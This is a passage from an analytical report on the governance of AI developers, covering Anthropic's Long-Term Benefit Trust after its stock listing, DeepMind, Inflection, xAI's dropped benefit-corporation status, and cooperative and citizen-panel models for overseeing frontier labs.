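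Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Stubbs took one of the two empty seats in October, and the other was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

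Cuéllar's move exposes a weakness in the rule against financial interests. A trustee can't own Anthropic shares but can later take a senior job there, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason not to annoy management. There is no sign that this affected Cuéllar's conduct. A waiting period of a few years would still be an easy safeguard, and would strengthen the claim that trustees are financially disinterested.

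### Influence that is hard to see

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a newsletter article on the filing (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its other formal power is a right to advance notice. Before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance if, for example, it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of its shares was about to change hands. The notice isn't a veto, but it gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they chose or replace them.

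Trustees also receive the company's assessments of a new model's abilities and safeguards before its release, and Anthropic consults them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety rules. So they are probably better informed than most of the overseers in the cases above. It is harder to establish how they use the information. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped an earlier promise to hold back training if its safeguards were inadequate. The public doesn't know whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it or asked for something in return.

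Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Trustees who thought Anthropic should slow down alone would therefore have to overcome the company's stated position, and their only strong means of doing so is to change the board.

Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department is also weak evidence of the trust's influence. In early 2026 the company refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with government contractors. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Dario Amodei led the refusal, and the trust had no visible part in it. The episode shows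 that Anthropic's founders were willing to lose business over a limit they cared about, but not what would happen if only the trustees cared about a limit.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a two-page commentary from the trust, so the trustees now have a regular place to speak publicly. If they ever seriously disagree with the company, readers can see whether they say so there.

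### What the filing settled

For years, critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had to guess at its terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that outsiders did not know how large a majority this required. If the threshold was low, or a few large investors could reach it, the trust had little power. The terms were still secret on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article.

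Four days later Anthropic published them. According to Rijo, its filing included the charter and bylaws, the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and a stockholders' agreement. The objection about secrecy is now largely out of date, though Anthropic answered it only when it needed public investors, more than three years after announcing the trust. Rijo's list does not include a voting agreement that loops had wanted to see. Anthropic also blacked out much of its supplier contracts, including the revenue targets attached to Google's funding.

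The listing also made the founders, rather than outside investors, the main threat to the trust. Amazon and Google have no general votes. If an override of the trust counts votes in the same way as other shareholder decisions, outside investors have at most 49.9% of the vote and can't reach any supermajority without the founders. To reach two-thirds, the founders would need the holders of about a third of the Class A votes, which include their own shares, and to reach 85% they would need about 70% of those votes.

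Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians doing too much, prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of investors can end the trust. Anthropic defends this override by arguing that an untested structure needs some way to correct mistakes. That argument was stronger in 2023, when the trust was new and chose only a minority of the board. It would be weaker if the people correcting the mistake were the managers whom the trustees were trying to restrain.

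Anthropic answers objections to founder control by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record, including the refusal that led to the defence dispute, gives this claim some support. But Anthropic created the trust because it thought good intentions were not enough, and that reasoning applies to its founders too.

### Trustees without a background in AI safety

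Mowshowitz wrote that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees in November 2026 were experts in global health, national security, economics and physics. The original trustees included an alignment researcher, Christiano, who now serves on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says it chooses trustees for a wide range of knowledge. That range is valuable because, for example, Bernanke has managed a financial crisis and Stubbs is used to judging whether evidence supports a claim. Trustees don't need to examine models themselves if they can choose directors who understand the examination.

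The trust's choice of directors weakens that defence. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has highly relevant experience from years in an industry where regulators can refuse a dangerous product, but neither man is an AI researcher. The directors who know most about the models are the founders, who run the company, so the committee depends on managers much as the Co-operative Group's elected directors did.

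One or two AI researchers among the trustees would help, as would technical staff who report to the trustees. The trustees need not all be AI researchers, many of whom have worked for a developer or hope to. The 2023 agreement lets trustees request resources as well as information, so they could probably ask for technical staff without changing any rules.

### Protection from shareholders

Anthropic is very well protected against shareholders who want faster profits, and few listed companies give outside investors so little power. Public shareholders can't win a general vote against the founders, and new share issues can't dilute the founders' majority. Even a hostile bidder who bought every Class A share on the market couldn't elect any directors.

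Nasdaq's rules for controlled companies also help to insulate the board. Anthropic is a controlled company because the trust can elect a majority of directors, so it doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei can sit on the committee. An exemption that Anthropic gained by having an independent trust therefore gave management more influence over the board. It also gave management a closer link to the trust, because trustees must give the nominating committee advance notice of new trustees.

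The money from Anthropic's listing may protect the company's freedom more than its voting rules do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the sale and expected to keep another $117 billion from it. Together, these are roughly three and a half times the $71 billion or so in commitments that fall due in the year after September 2026. If trustees wanted to delay a model for several months, management could not easily argue that the company would run out of money. Few other developers could afford such a delay as easily.

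Its longer commitments, however, come to roughly $900 billion. Suppliers also have contractual power that doesn't depend on votes. Rijo reported that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic might miss if it paused for long. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips, at 9% interest, or 13% during a "breach period" under the contract. Zinner cautioned that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But suppliers wouldn't need to apply pressure if managers avoided a pause because they knew the terms.

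### Accountability to the public

Excluding shareholders doesn't by itself make a company accountable to anyone else. The usual objection to trustees who appoint their successors applies to Anthropic's trust, although the company also has a say in appointments. Trustees may now serve any number of one-year terms.

The public also has little recourse in court. Under the 2023 design, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, those with a clear right to sue them would therefore be the same parties the trust was supposed to restrain. The listing made it easier for small shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors, but not the trustees. Because Anthropic isn't a charity, no attorney general has the kind of power over it that California's and Delaware's had over OpenAI's restructuring.

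The public has something like a financial claim on Anthropic. In October 2026 the company announced an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and committed 5% of its shares to it, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay people directly, including workers harmed by AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

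The fund has no general voting rights, so it can't restrain management. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company rather than a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that the fund could give money in different ways, but it also means the fund lacks the official supervision a charity would have. Unlike Bosch's charity, the fund isn't separate from the business, so Anthropic's directors can probably decide how much of the promised money to give away and when.

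A bigger fund could also make it harder to stop a dangerous release. If a pause cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, the fund would lose about $14 billion that might have gone to people in need. The trustees are better protected from this conflict than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are, because they don't manage the fund and have no duty to maximise it, but Anthropic's own directors don't have this protection.

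Anthropic could give the public a say without giving up its protection from shareholders. The trustees could follow the example of Organically Grown Company and let universities, consumer organisations or groups that study AI safety nominate one trustee. The trust had an empty seat when the company went public, so no trustee would have had to leave.

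## Safeguards dropped or refused at other AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic still have overseers who can outvote or replace at least some of their managers' allies. Looking only at these two companies risks survivorship bias. DeepMind's founders never got the independent oversight they wanted, and Inflection AI and xAI started with public-benefit commitments that soon stopped mattering.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

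Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in early 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Google promised an ethics board as part of the deal. According to 9to5Google, which drew on an article in the magazine 1843, the two companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The OpenAI Foundation does not have that right of sole control over AGI today.

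Neither company published the agreement or the board members' names. All three founders were rumoured to be members, which would have given the people building AGI a say in what happened to it. Later accounts describe only one meeting, held at SpaceX in 2015.

The agreement would also have been hard to enforce. Google owned DeepMind, and English law lets shareholders dismiss a company's directors by a simple majority vote. If Google had broken its promise, DeepMind's directors would have had to sue the shareholder that could dismiss them. An independent trust could have sued more safely if it had been a party to the contract. The board's special power applied only to AGI, so someone would first have had to decide that AGI had arrived.

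DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get a separate legal status with its own board, and told staff in 2017 that they planned to separate from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which relied on a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the options they put forward included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind said publicly that it had explored various structures over the years and that its partnership with Google was very successful.

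### Why Google could refuse

The founders had far more bargaining power before the sale than after it. Suppose DeepMind was worth $10 billion to Google as a subsidiary, $7 billion if the founders and some of their staff quit, and $6 billion as an independent company that licensed its technology to Google. Google would refuse to let it go, because independence would cost Google $4 billion and a walkout only $3 billion. Before the sale, the founders could have left Google with nothing by selling to someone else or not selling. Google might then have agreed to independent control, since $6 billion would still have been much more than the price it paid.

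DeepMind also depended on Google's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. To become independent, DeepMind would have needed another funder or a promise from Alphabet to keep paying for research it no longer controlled. Alphabet's directors would have struggled to justify that promise to shareholders, since they would also have been giving up a valuable asset.

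The failed talks left DeepMind's remaining autonomy dependent on Alphabet's goodwill and on Hassabis's standing within the company. Independence would not necessarily have made DeepMind more accountable to the public, though, because its founders might have replaced Google's executives as the people nobody could overrule.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily management, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Outsiders have no public contract or charter against which to check that assurance.

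### How Inflection's staff left its purpose behind

Suleyman left Google in 2022. That March he founded Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company built its own AI models and a free chatbot called Pi, designed to be a friendly companion.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and other Inflection staff. Writing in Fortune that day, Robison (2024) described the deal as a "non-acquisition" of a startup valued at $4 billion. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later investigated the deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists its main parts:

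- Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Inflection and its shareholders accepted money in return for giving up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased the credit available to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Some of the staff who had moved would give Inflection technical help for a while.

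The CMA redacted the prices, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) put the total at $650 million, most of it for the licence. Inflection had about 70 employees, so the total came to more than $9 million per employee.

Microsoft told the CMA it had not wanted to buy all of Inflection, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's users or brand. Another party, whose name the CMA redacted, said the deal let the former team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's resources while the rest of Inflection turned to business customers. The CMA found the evidence broadly consistent with these explanations.

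The deal got around PBC law because that law applies to a company and its directors, not its employees. Shareholders normally vote on a merger or a sale of nearly all the company's assets, but employees can resign without anyone's permission, and a company that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology. Inflection could keep its legal form, its chatbot and its name. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, the day the deal was announced. The people who could build the next model now worked for Microsoft, an ordinary company whose directors had no duty to pursue Inflection's public benefit.

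The regulator concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, and treated the deal as a merger. It also said that hiring a team with the right know-how might count as a merger even if the buyer acquired nothing else. In September 2024 it cleared the deal because Pi had very few users and put little competitive pressure on its rivals. As a competition regulator, it didn't consider what had happened to Inflection's public-benefit commitments, and no other authority was responsible for doing so.

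Inflection's directors did not necessarily betray those commitments. Pi had not sustained its user growth, and the CMA thought the company would have faced significant challenges in achieving its ambitions. The directors may have judged that a paid licence was better for everyone than a slow decline. The waiver that the CMA describes barred claims against Microsoft but did not mention claims that shareholders who disagreed might bring against Inflection's own directors. No such lawsuit is publicly known.

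Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's whole staff four months before it carried out a similar, smaller plan at Inflection. Google made a comparable deal with Character.AI in August 2024, licensing its technology and hiring its founders, including Noam Shazeer, and some of its researchers. Character.AI kept the chats that it later put up for sale in bankruptcy, after Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. A company's promises to its users or the public do not carry over when its researchers move to another employer.

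### xAI's unannounced repeal

Musk registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, and its purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment ...". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an outside assessment of the company's impact every year and a published report.

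xAI had removed the public benefit language from its charter by 9 May 2024, according to Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*. It had held public benefit status for at most 14 months, barely long enough for one annual report to come due.

xAI filed the change with Nevada's secretary of state but did not announce it. Anyone who requested the documents could have found out, but few people had a reason to look. Even the state's online summary was little help. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), printed a month after xAI's formation, lists it only as a for-profit domestic corporation, so a reader would have had to open the articles themselves to learn that it had any special status to lose.

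Almost a year after xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation, Fortune (2025) still named it alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen that structure. The change became public later in 2025, when journalists reported on the Nevada records. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* pointed out that when xAI made the change, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission for profit.

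xAI has not publicly explained the decision. It announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024, so it may have been tidying its charter for investors, or it may have wanted to avoid the annual assessment. Musk came closest to discussing the subject at the OpenAI trial in April 2026. Asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, he said it "creates some safety risk", and he agreed that this applied to xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer also asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI. Musk answered that he had created OpenAI, and added, "Why would I create another one?", Piedmont Exedra reported. That explains why xAI was not a nonprofit. It doesn't explain why a for-profit company needed to drop a duty that still allowed it to make profits.

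xAI acquired X, Musk's social media company, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as deals "between entities under common control". Musk signed the announcement of the second deal, which valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The AI business is now part of SpaceX, a Texas company whose founder, Musk, can elect the whole board.

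xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages in July 2025 and made sexualised images of real people the following winter, well after the company dropped its benefit status. Keeping that status would probably not have prevented this, because a controlling shareholder chooses the directors who balance profit against public benefit. Delaware's rules would also have let such a shareholder drop the status. Elon Musk controlled xAI before and after the change, so there is little reason to blame it for the incidents. The public lost only a yearly report that might have shown whether the company was taking such risks seriously.

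### What might have protected each company

Each failure would have needed a different remedy. DeepMind's founders needed binding terms before they sold the company, such as a special share held by an independent trust. xAI needed someone other than Musk with a veto over changes to its charter. Anthropic's trust has a version of this veto through its majority on the board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general, so it is unlikely to repeal its safeguards as quietly as xAI did.

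Inflection's problem is the hardest to solve. An overseer could insist on approving any licence of the company's most important technology and any waiver of claims over poached staff. That would have let the overseer turn down Microsoft's money but not keep the staff, because California, where Inflection was based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Refusing the deal could have left Inflection without its researchers or the $650 million.

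Size gives OpenAI and Anthropic some protection, because few rivals could take on thousands of employees in a weekend, but a rival may need only a few of them. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini models, and John Jumper, a co-inventor of the protein-folding system AlphaFold, who went to Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that some colleagues were leaving to get shares in rivals before those companies went public. Overseers who make a developer more cautious could also lose researchers if the caution lowers the value of the researchers' shares.

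In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque compares the conduct of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their promises to benefit humanity. In her summary of the findings, *Coming Soon* (2026), she concludes that special structures cannot withstand financial pressure, and that approaching stock market listings increase that pressure. Inflection fits this conclusion fairly well, because its team left for a company with more money. DeepMind and xAI are weaker support. DeepMind never got the structure its founders wanted, so it can't show how that structure would have performed under pressure, and nobody outside xAI knows whether investors had anything to do with the repeal.

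All three companies are also well known because something went wrong, so their cases can't show how often safeguards fail. None of them had an independent overseer who tried to stop a dangerous model and failed. The cases do show that a safeguard can disappear without a public fight like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Since the press took more than a year to notice xAI's repeal, other AI companies may have made similar changes that nobody has reported. Researchers could easily check the state filings of every developer that has called itself a benefit corporation to find out.

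## Cooperatives that build AI and proposals for larger ones

Musk could drop xAI's status as a benefit corporation because he controlled the company. A cooperative spreads votes among its members, so a founder can't change its purpose alone. At least one cooperative builds AI, though on a tiny scale, and several groups have proposed using cooperative methods at larger developers.

### READ-COOP and Transkribus

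READ-COOP, a European cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, a service that turns images of old documents into searchable text. Archives and historians use it for records that few people can read, such as early court papers. By December 2024, Transkribus had processed over 100 million pages, according to *READ-COOP and Transkribus*.

Universities developed the technology with €10.6 million of European Union grants between 2013 and 2019, then helped found the cooperative to keep the service running. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025), most of them members of its board, tell its history in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. They searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI for others to use.

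Members of READ-COOP buy shares at €250 each. A person has one vote, while an institution gets one vote for four shares and up to five votes for 20. Investors who don't use the service can hold at most a quarter of all votes, according to its *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022). Members elect and dismiss the directors, and those with a tenth of the votes can call a special meeting.

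READ-COOP now has more than 250 members, according to READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past*. In October 2024 it had 227 members and 235,000 user accounts, so only about one user in a thousand had a say in how it was run. Attendance at the annual meeting, including proxies, fell from 62% of members in 2020 to 29% in 2025 as the membership grew. The 2025 figure is still far higher than turnout in large customer-owned organisations.

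Individual members of READ-COOP pay €62.50 a year and institutions pay €250. At those rates, the 227 members would have paid about €38,000 a year, probably too little to employ one engineer. The cooperative earns most of its income by selling credits and subscriptions for processing documents and by taking on large contracts for archives. Staff costs were 85% of its turnover until it cut jobs in early 2024, which brought them down to 70%.

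READ-COOP first used the University of Innsbruck's computers but has since moved to its own, which it pays for out of its income. It has also kept development cheap by adapting TrOCR, a text-recognition model that Microsoft researchers published, and training it on transcriptions that members corrected and agreed to share.

Terras and colleagues write that every co-owner would have to agree before READ-COOP could become a conventional business, but its statutes allow three-quarters of the votes cast to change its legal form or dissolve it. If fewer than half of all votes are present, a second meeting can decide with any attendance. If 41% of votes were present at that meeting, the same share as in 2025, holders of about 30% of all votes could carry the decision. Members could also vote to share what was left after a dissolution, so the cooperative has no complete asset lock. No such vote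 has taken place, and universities and archives have less reason to want one than building society members did.

Thibault Clérice, who reviewed the first version of the history, doubted that cooperative ownership explained Transkribus's success. He pointed out that it was the first service of its kind that needed no technical skill, and that its closed models keep users from leaving. When Terras and colleagues surveyed members, discounts were one of the three most common reasons for joining. In their revised version, they accept that READ-COOP may be an outlier. READ-COOP does show that a cooperative can run a specialised AI service for years after public money has built it. But errors in transcribing historical records don't endanger anyone, so its members have never had to choose between income and the safety of outsiders.

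READ-COOP also faces competition from companies its members don't control. The programme for its 2026 conference, *State of Transkribus* (2026), describes general-purpose models entering its field.

### Building AI and using it

Lists of AI cooperatives often include organisations that only use AI. In *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI*, Scholz and Tortorici acknowledge that most early examples are large farm cooperatives. The Indian cooperative IFFCO uses AI to guide fertiliser use, and the dairy cooperatives FrieslandCampina and Fonterra use it to check quality and analyse milk production. These cooperatives could be demanding customers of an AI developer, but they can't dismiss its managers.

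A few worker cooperatives build AI or related products. In Britain, Animorph makes augmented-reality tools for people with dementia. In Kenya, Kauna Malgwi, a former content moderator for a Meta subcontractor, helped start the Gamayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative. Its moderators, data labellers and engineers are exploring whether they can develop and own local AI models. Neither cooperative trains models close to the frontier.

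### Three proposals and their sceptics

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes ways for frontier developers to share power without becoming cooperatives. Committees of workers, from top engineers to support staff, would have a say in decisions that managers now make. A rotating council of experts and members of the public would take on the most contentious questions. It could hold a seat on the board or work under contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does when it reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Juries of specialists would score how serious a model's worrying test results are.

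*Shared Code* acknowledges the weakness of relying on staff, who may lack information and may not serve the public when a few of them stand to become very rich. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI fits that warning.

A second proposal, *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence*, would give the people who label data and correct a model's answers part-ownership of the model and a royalty whenever it earned money. In return, they would accept lower pay. Workers surveyed on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, were willing to give up 25% of their earnings for such a stake.

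This could work for a small model built mostly from human labelling. But if a model cost $1 billion to train and $50 million of that was labellers' pay, labellers who gave up a quarter of their pay would contribute $12.5 million, or 1.25% of the cost. Like data equity, the arrangement would give workers some of the profits but little control.

The most ambitious proposal is an alliance of cooperatives, public bodies and social movements. Scholz and Tortorici, in *Cooperative AI?*, want cooperatives to form federations that share costs and risks. Cities would supply money and legitimacy in return for stakes too small to control the cooperatives. Unions would press for laws giving workers a say in how AI is designed. Scholz and Mark Esposito, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, call the result a "solidarity stack". It would include cooperative data centres, data that its contributors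 govern, and open models such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities trained on public computers.

Their precedent is rural electricity in the United States, where federal support in the 1930s helped residents build power networks that now serve about 42 million people. It is a good precedent for financing expensive equipment but a weaker one for accountability, because few members of these cooperatives vote.

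Some people in the cooperative movement think it doesn't need to own AI developers. Siebert argued in platform.coop's *Cooperatives Should Embrace the Opportunities of AI* that much of the necessary code was already free to use, and that existing cooperatives could pool their data and jointly own the models trained on it. This makes sense if the aim is to give members useful tools on fair terms, as READ-COOP does, but it would leave the managers of frontier developers as powerful as before.

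Critics on the left doubt that cooperatives can challenge large companies. Scholz and Tortorici quote the political theorist Jodi Dean's remark that "Goldman Sachs doesn't care if you raise chickens". They also cite Rosa Luxemburg's argument that competition forces worker-owners to treat themselves as a capitalist employer would. Her argument applies strongly to AI, because a cooperative racing other developers would face the same pressure to release early.

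### The arithmetic of capital

Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion. To raise as much, a cooperative with 100 million members would need $813 from each, and one with 5,000 workers would need about $16 million from each. A cooperative that raised $250 from each member, close to the price of a READ-COOP share, would need 325 million members.

Many people in rich countries could afford $813, about the price of three and a half years of a $20 monthly subscription. But each would be better off letting others pay, since anyone could use the model without risking money on its developer. The offering was also only one round of fundraising. Anthropic's longer-term commitments of roughly $900 billion would come to $9,000 a member, although revenue from customers would cover part of that.

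Cooperatives could raise some of the money from outside investors who have no votes. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003* (2003), which governs READ-COOP's legal form, allows holders of certain securities to attend a European cooperative's general meetings but not to vote. If 100 million members put in $100 each and investors supplied the other $71.3 billion, the members would provide 12% of the money and hold all the votes.

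Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic with almost no voting rights, but investors in a user cooperative would face an additional risk, because its members could vote to cut their own prices. A cooperative that could make a profit of $10 billion a year at market prices could end up making none. Investors would probably insist on a minimum return or a limit on discounts, and either would restrict what members could decide.

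Borrowing avoids that problem but makes it harder to stop a release. Interest on $81.3 billion at 9%, the rate on Broadcom's notes for Anthropic, would be $7.3 billion a year, or $73 a member, and would be due even while a model was on hold. Lenders can also end up in control, as the Co-operative Bank's bondholders did in 2013.

Governments could supply the money, as the European Union did for Transkribus, but the sum would have to be several thousand times larger. A government could require outside testing in return, which could benefit people who will never be members. Public funding could also make the cooperative dependent on a government that wanted to use its models. Scholz and Tortorici warn that cooperatives set up by governments in many African countries became tools of state control.

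Starting from an open model would greatly reduce the cost, as it did for READ-COOP. But the original model's developer has already decided what it can do and whether to release it. A cooperative can add safeguards to its own version, but it can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Training a new frontier model would still be expensive. Scholz and Tortorici note that even DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open models, depends on vast computing power.

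A federation could draw on many more people. The International Cooperative Alliance represents roughly a billion members worldwide, and $81 from each would match Anthropic's offering. But Scholz and Esposito point out that the alliance exists mainly for representation and advocacy, not for running shared computing. A federation of large farm cooperatives, banks and insurers is more plausible. These organizations could afford specialists to watch the managers, as the banks that owned Visa could. But their ordinary members would elect representatives who then elected the people in charge, an arrangement that served the Co-operative Group badly.

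These sources of money would be most useful in combination, for instance to pay for a specialised medical model built on an open one. None of them would easily finance a frontier developer that its members could also afford to stop.

### Sharing control without buying the company

A developer can give outsiders some control without asking them for capital. The table applies the accountability questions to three ways of doing this.

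| Question | Directors elected by staff or users | Special share with a veto | Randomly chosen citizen panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop or replace management? | The elected directors, if they have a majority or find allies | The holder can block specified actions but dismiss nobody | The panel, only if its decisions bind the company |
| Are they informed? | They see board papers but may need help to judge them | Only if the company must report to the holder | They depend on whoever briefs them |
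| Can they act without wrecking the company? | Usually, because the board acts as a whole | Often, because managers stay in post, though a long block is costly | Yes, if they set rules in advance |
| Can their power be removed? | A charter change can abolish their seats | Only with the holder's consent, if the charter says so | Easily, if the panel is advisory |
| Who checks them? | Voters, though few may take part | Whoever appoints the holder's board | Later panels, and the public if the panel publishes its reasons |

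#### Elected directors

Even a single director elected by staff could decide a vote on a divided board. At Anthropic, the founders' three directors win if one of the trust's four joins them. If the founders gave one of their seats to a director elected by staff, gaining one trust director would only bring them to a three-to-three tie, and the staff's director would decide the vote.

READ-COOP's experience suggests that the rules should say who can fill a staff seat on the board. The two employees on its board in October 2024 were the managing director and the employees' representative, who became co-executive director the following May. That may have suited a cooperative of 36 people, but a frontier developer's managers already have enough influence over its board. A staff director should therefore not report directly to the chief executive or be easy for managers to dismiss.

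User elections would face low turnout and organised campaigns, as elections in other large membership organisations do. People who never use the products would have no vote. An elected director would also have to keep most of the company's secrets, so voters might never learn that their director had opposed a dangerous release.

#### A share with a veto

*Shared Code* proposes that an outside organisation committed to the company's stated values hold what is often called a golden share. The holder could use it to block the company's actions, but only for certain kinds of violation. It need not own any of the business, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it would not lose money by stopping a release.

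The trigger for the block should be something an outsider could check, such as a model reaching a set score on a test of dangerous abilities before an independent evaluator had approved its safeguards. The arrival of AGI, the trigger in DeepMind's agreement with Google, would be too vague. The block should stay in force during any dispute, because a court could take months to rule and the company could otherwise release the model in that time.

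After the Hugging Face break-in, it would make sense for the veto to cover training and internal use too. The holder would need its own technical staff and a budget that the developer couldn't cut. Because nobody else would have a veto, somebody would have to be able to replace the holder's leaders if they were idle or captured. Universities and consumer groups could each appoint some of the leaders for fixed terms.

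#### Citizen panels

Choosing people at random avoids the problem of low turnout. Suppose an organised group makes up 1% of an AI service's users. If all of them vote and only 0.5% of the other users do, the group wins an election by about two to one. On a panel of 100 people drawn at random from all users, the group would hold one seat on average.

A company could also draw the panel from the general public in several countries, which would be the most direct way to include people who have never dealt with the developer. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who refuse, so the organisers would have to balance the panel by age, education and other traits.

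*Shared Code* cites Belgium's permanent citizens' council as evidence that citizens' panels can be effective and popular. But panels need time to hear from experts, so one would be little use when a developer had only hours to decide. A panel could be more useful for deciding in advance how much risk to strangers is acceptable in return for benefits such as faster medical research. AI researchers have no special authority on that question because it is about values. The developer shouldn't choose the experts who brief the panel, since that choice could influence the panel's answer.

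#### A mixed design

The three methods could work together. A citizen panel would set the limits every two years, and an outside organisation with a special share would block any model that exceeded them. A director elected by the staff would press managers to pass on bad test results. Investors could keep their shares and earnings, so the developer could still raise money on the scale of Anthropic's listing, though probably at a lower price.

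The people who control a developer now would have to agree to this. At Anthropic, for example, the founders could block the necessary change to the charter. *Shared Code* warns that companies that wait too long may be unable to change course without upsetting powerful stakeholders. Outsiders have the best chance of securing such a change when a developer needs something from them, as OpenAI did from two attorneys general in 2025.
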